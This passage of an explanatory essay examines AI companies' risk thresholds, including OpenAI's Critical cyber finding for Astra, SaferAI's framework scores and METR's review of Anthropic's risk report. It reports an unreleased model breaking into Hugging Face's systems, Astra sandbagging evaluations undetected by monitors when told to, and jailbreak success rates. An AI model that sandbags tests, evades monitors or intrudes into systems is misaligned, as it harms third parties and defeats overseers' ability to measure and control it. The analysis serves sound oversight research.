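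Expert judgment can also change the alert threshold. When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, internal and sometimes external experts assess how close it is to the critical level. Usually the company then plans stronger safeguards. But if the experts think the model is still far from that level and the risk is acceptable, Google may change the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable if the test was easier than it looked, but it requires outsiders to trust the company, because they can't easily tell whether it changed the threshold to correct a poor test or to meet a release date.

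A company rarely has to abandon a model that crosses a threshold. Google can release a model at a critical level if its reviewers conclude from a safety case (a structured argument supported by evidence) that safeguards have reduced the remaining risk enough.

### How this differs from a level in PISA

If PISA wrongly places one of the 5,619 pupils it tested in England in the top levels, the share of pupils in those levels rises by only about 0.02 percentage points, and errors in the other direction tend to cancel it out. A company that misjudges its only new model has no other results to offset the mistake.

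Companies often ask whether they can rule a capability out, which is a stricter question than whether the model probably has it. Suppose a company estimates that its model is 0.8 logits below a threshold, with a standard error of 0.6. If the error follows a normal curve, there is a 9% chance that the model is above the threshold. A company that acts only on the more likely answer would treat the model as safe. One that tolerates at most a 5% chance of being wrong could not rule the capability out, because the estimate would have to be about one logit below the threshold. A better test with a standard error of 0.3 would reduce that margin to about half a logit, so the company could clear more models without taking more risk.

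The 5% limit is only an illustration, but it shows why the number of models for which a company "cannot rule out" a capability depends partly on how good its tests are. A cautious company with very poor tests would have to apply stronger safeguards to nearly all its models.

The rules for combining results also differ. PISA expects a student at a level to solve most of its tasks, so success on some can make up for failure on others. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a rule without this kind of compensation for deciding who should have access to an AI system. They rate each system on four axes: its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. Each axis indicates one of three tiers, and the system goes into the highest tier indicated. A model with modest capability that can acquire resources and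 start other agents on its own could belong in the top tier because of its autonomy alone, and its developer couldn't lower the tier by calling it an educational tool.

The any-axis rule makes sense when a single dangerous property is enough to cause harm. It also puts many more systems in the top tier. Suppose each axis independently indicates the top tier for 10% of systems:

| Rule | Share of systems in the top tier |
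|---|---|
| One particular axis | 10% |
| At least three of the four axes | 0.4% |
| Any of the four axes | 34% |

In practice the axes overlap, so the effect would be smaller. But adding an axis can raise the share and never lower it, and the same is true of rating a system too high on one axis. Missing fewer dangerous systems means restricting more harmless ones.

Company frameworks work similarly. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that meets either of two conditions is rated Critical for cyberattacks, even if it is harmless in biology.

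Other companies' models don't affect whether a model has crossed a threshold, but they can affect the decision to release it. When Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider whether equally capable models with weaker safeguards are already public, because releasing its own would then add little danger.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. It had rated its previous models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. The announcement contained no scores and referred only to expert assessments and internal tests from the preceding days.

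OpenAI acted before it had better evidence. It moved testing into isolated environments, restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, and paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements. It also began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, including during training.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports the test results and says that Astra meets the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the program far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. In the process, it found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

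Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it combined several new flaws into an attack that let it run commands on the computer once the browser opened a file. In the operating system, it gave an ordinary user account full control.

The perfect score on ExploitBench is the weakest piece of this evidence, because the test uses known flaws and the threshold concerns unknown ones. The attacks on the browser and operating system are much closer to what the threshold describes. But the threshold requires success against "many" critical systems, and the published examples cover only a few. OpenAI's conclusion therefore depends on judging that a model able to attack a leading browser successfully could do the same to many other targets. The conclusion is plausible, but the scores alone don't establish it. The August decision needed less evidence,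 because it required only serious doubt that the model was below the threshold.

On another company's scale, Astra was not at the top. As noted earlier, it solved none of the "Elite" challenges in Irregular's FrontierCyber test.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement. It had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards, and it initially limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Some of the delay came instead from a two-week pause in some training, which OpenAI began after a different unreleased model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

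Whether the new safeguards are sufficient is again a matter of judgment. In tests with "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has further protections, such as filters and account monitoring, but the model's refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker.

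OpenAI also found that when testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. A low score from a similar model would therefore be weaker grounds for ruling out a capability, though the finding doesn't cast doubt on Astra's high scores.

### Vague thresholds and weaker commitments

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition, which makes it hard for outsiders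 to predict a company's decisions or check whether it has kept its commitments.

These scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a careful company may do more than it promises. The scores also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google's frameworks, but the newer thresholds quoted above contain no test scores either.

The online post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the 2025 framework's High threshold for cyberattacks as vague. It also objects that the threshold requires AI to automate attacks, since AI might make human attackers far more effective before it can replace them. According to the post, it is also unclear how much evidence would be enough to show that safeguards against misuse work.

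Anthropic says it does not tie its thresholds to particular tests because tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or set off false alarms, and because the most accurate tests change too often to write into a policy. The saturated tests in earlier sections support this argument. A rule that a model crosses the threshold when it scores 80% on some benchmark could be obsolete within a year. But a company could publish the test and the cutoff for each new model before running the evaluation, then change both for the next model. That would keep the flexibility while making it harder to change the threshold after seeing the result.

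The thresholds can be hard to define. Anthropic concedes that its threshold for automated AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include such automation. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. Under the July version, a model doesn't cross the threshold if AI research speeds up greatly but other obstacles keep overall progress steady.

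The SaferAI researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. Anthropic has since changed its policy in a way that critics can reasonably call weaker. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and no longer commits to following those recommendations on its own.

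Anthropic defends the change by arguing that the overall risk depends on all developers. It says that if one company paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose the ability to do research on leading models. It still promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Google similarly says that some safeguards have little value for society unless the whole industry adopts them.

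This is a real collective action problem, but every company can make the same argument. If each one relaxes its standards because the others might, standards can fall even though nobody wanted them to. The SaferAI researchers give a similar warning about companies that measure their own risk relative to their competitors' risk.

### Outside checks on a company's judgment

Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold it then used for AI research. It concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although its policy required a similar analysis only for models that had done so.

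Outside review becomes more useful as such decisions depend more on judgment. In October 2026, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, which claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from Anthropic's models pursuing the wrong goals was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because it had confidence in Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

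METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report alone could not have learned this. A conclusion that depends on a model's limited capabilities also has to be revisited with each stronger model, however good the safeguards are said to be.

Anthropic aims to make outside review a regular practice, but its policy guarantees a review in only two situations. One is when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for it. The other is when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and the public version omits information readers would need to judge the risk. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their criticisms as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

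### Why the thresholds don't add up to a share

It may be tempting to combine the companies' decisions into one figure, such as the percentage of leading models at their developer's highest threshold. The companies' scales are too different for that:

| Company | Thresholds for cyberattacks | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons | What the model's help is compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
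| OpenAI | High and Critical | High and Critical | Tools available in 2021 (for High in biology and chemistry) |
| Google | One critical level | One tracked and one critical level | A world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | None | Known weapons and new weapons | The best AI models of 2023 (for new weapons) |

Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each had an equally capable model that could greatly help human attackers but could not break into hardened systems by itself. Google's model might be at the company's highest threshold for cyberattacks, because Google has only one. OpenAI's would be at High, the lower of its two thresholds. Anthropic's would have no cyber rating. The share at the highest threshold would be one in three, or one in two without Anthropic, although the models are equally capable. If Google added a second, higher threshold that its model did not reach, the share would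 fall to zero.

The figure also depends on the standard of proof. On 7 August, Astra would have counted if the figure included models for which a company could not rule out the capability, but not if it included only confirmed cases. By September, Astra would have counted under either standard.

Even the list of dangerous capabilities varies between organizations. The Fudan team called self-replication a red line, but in October 2024 Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication to a checkpoint that prompts further testing, because it had decided that the ability, at the level it originally considered, didn't require stronger safeguards. Definitions may also vary within a company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, used alongside its Preparedness Framework, notes that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

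The denominator is also unclear, because each company rates its own models and many developers of open-weight models have no framework. Leaving those models out would ignore the ones that are hardest to control, while counting them as below the threshold would assume, without an assessment, that they lack the dangerous capability.
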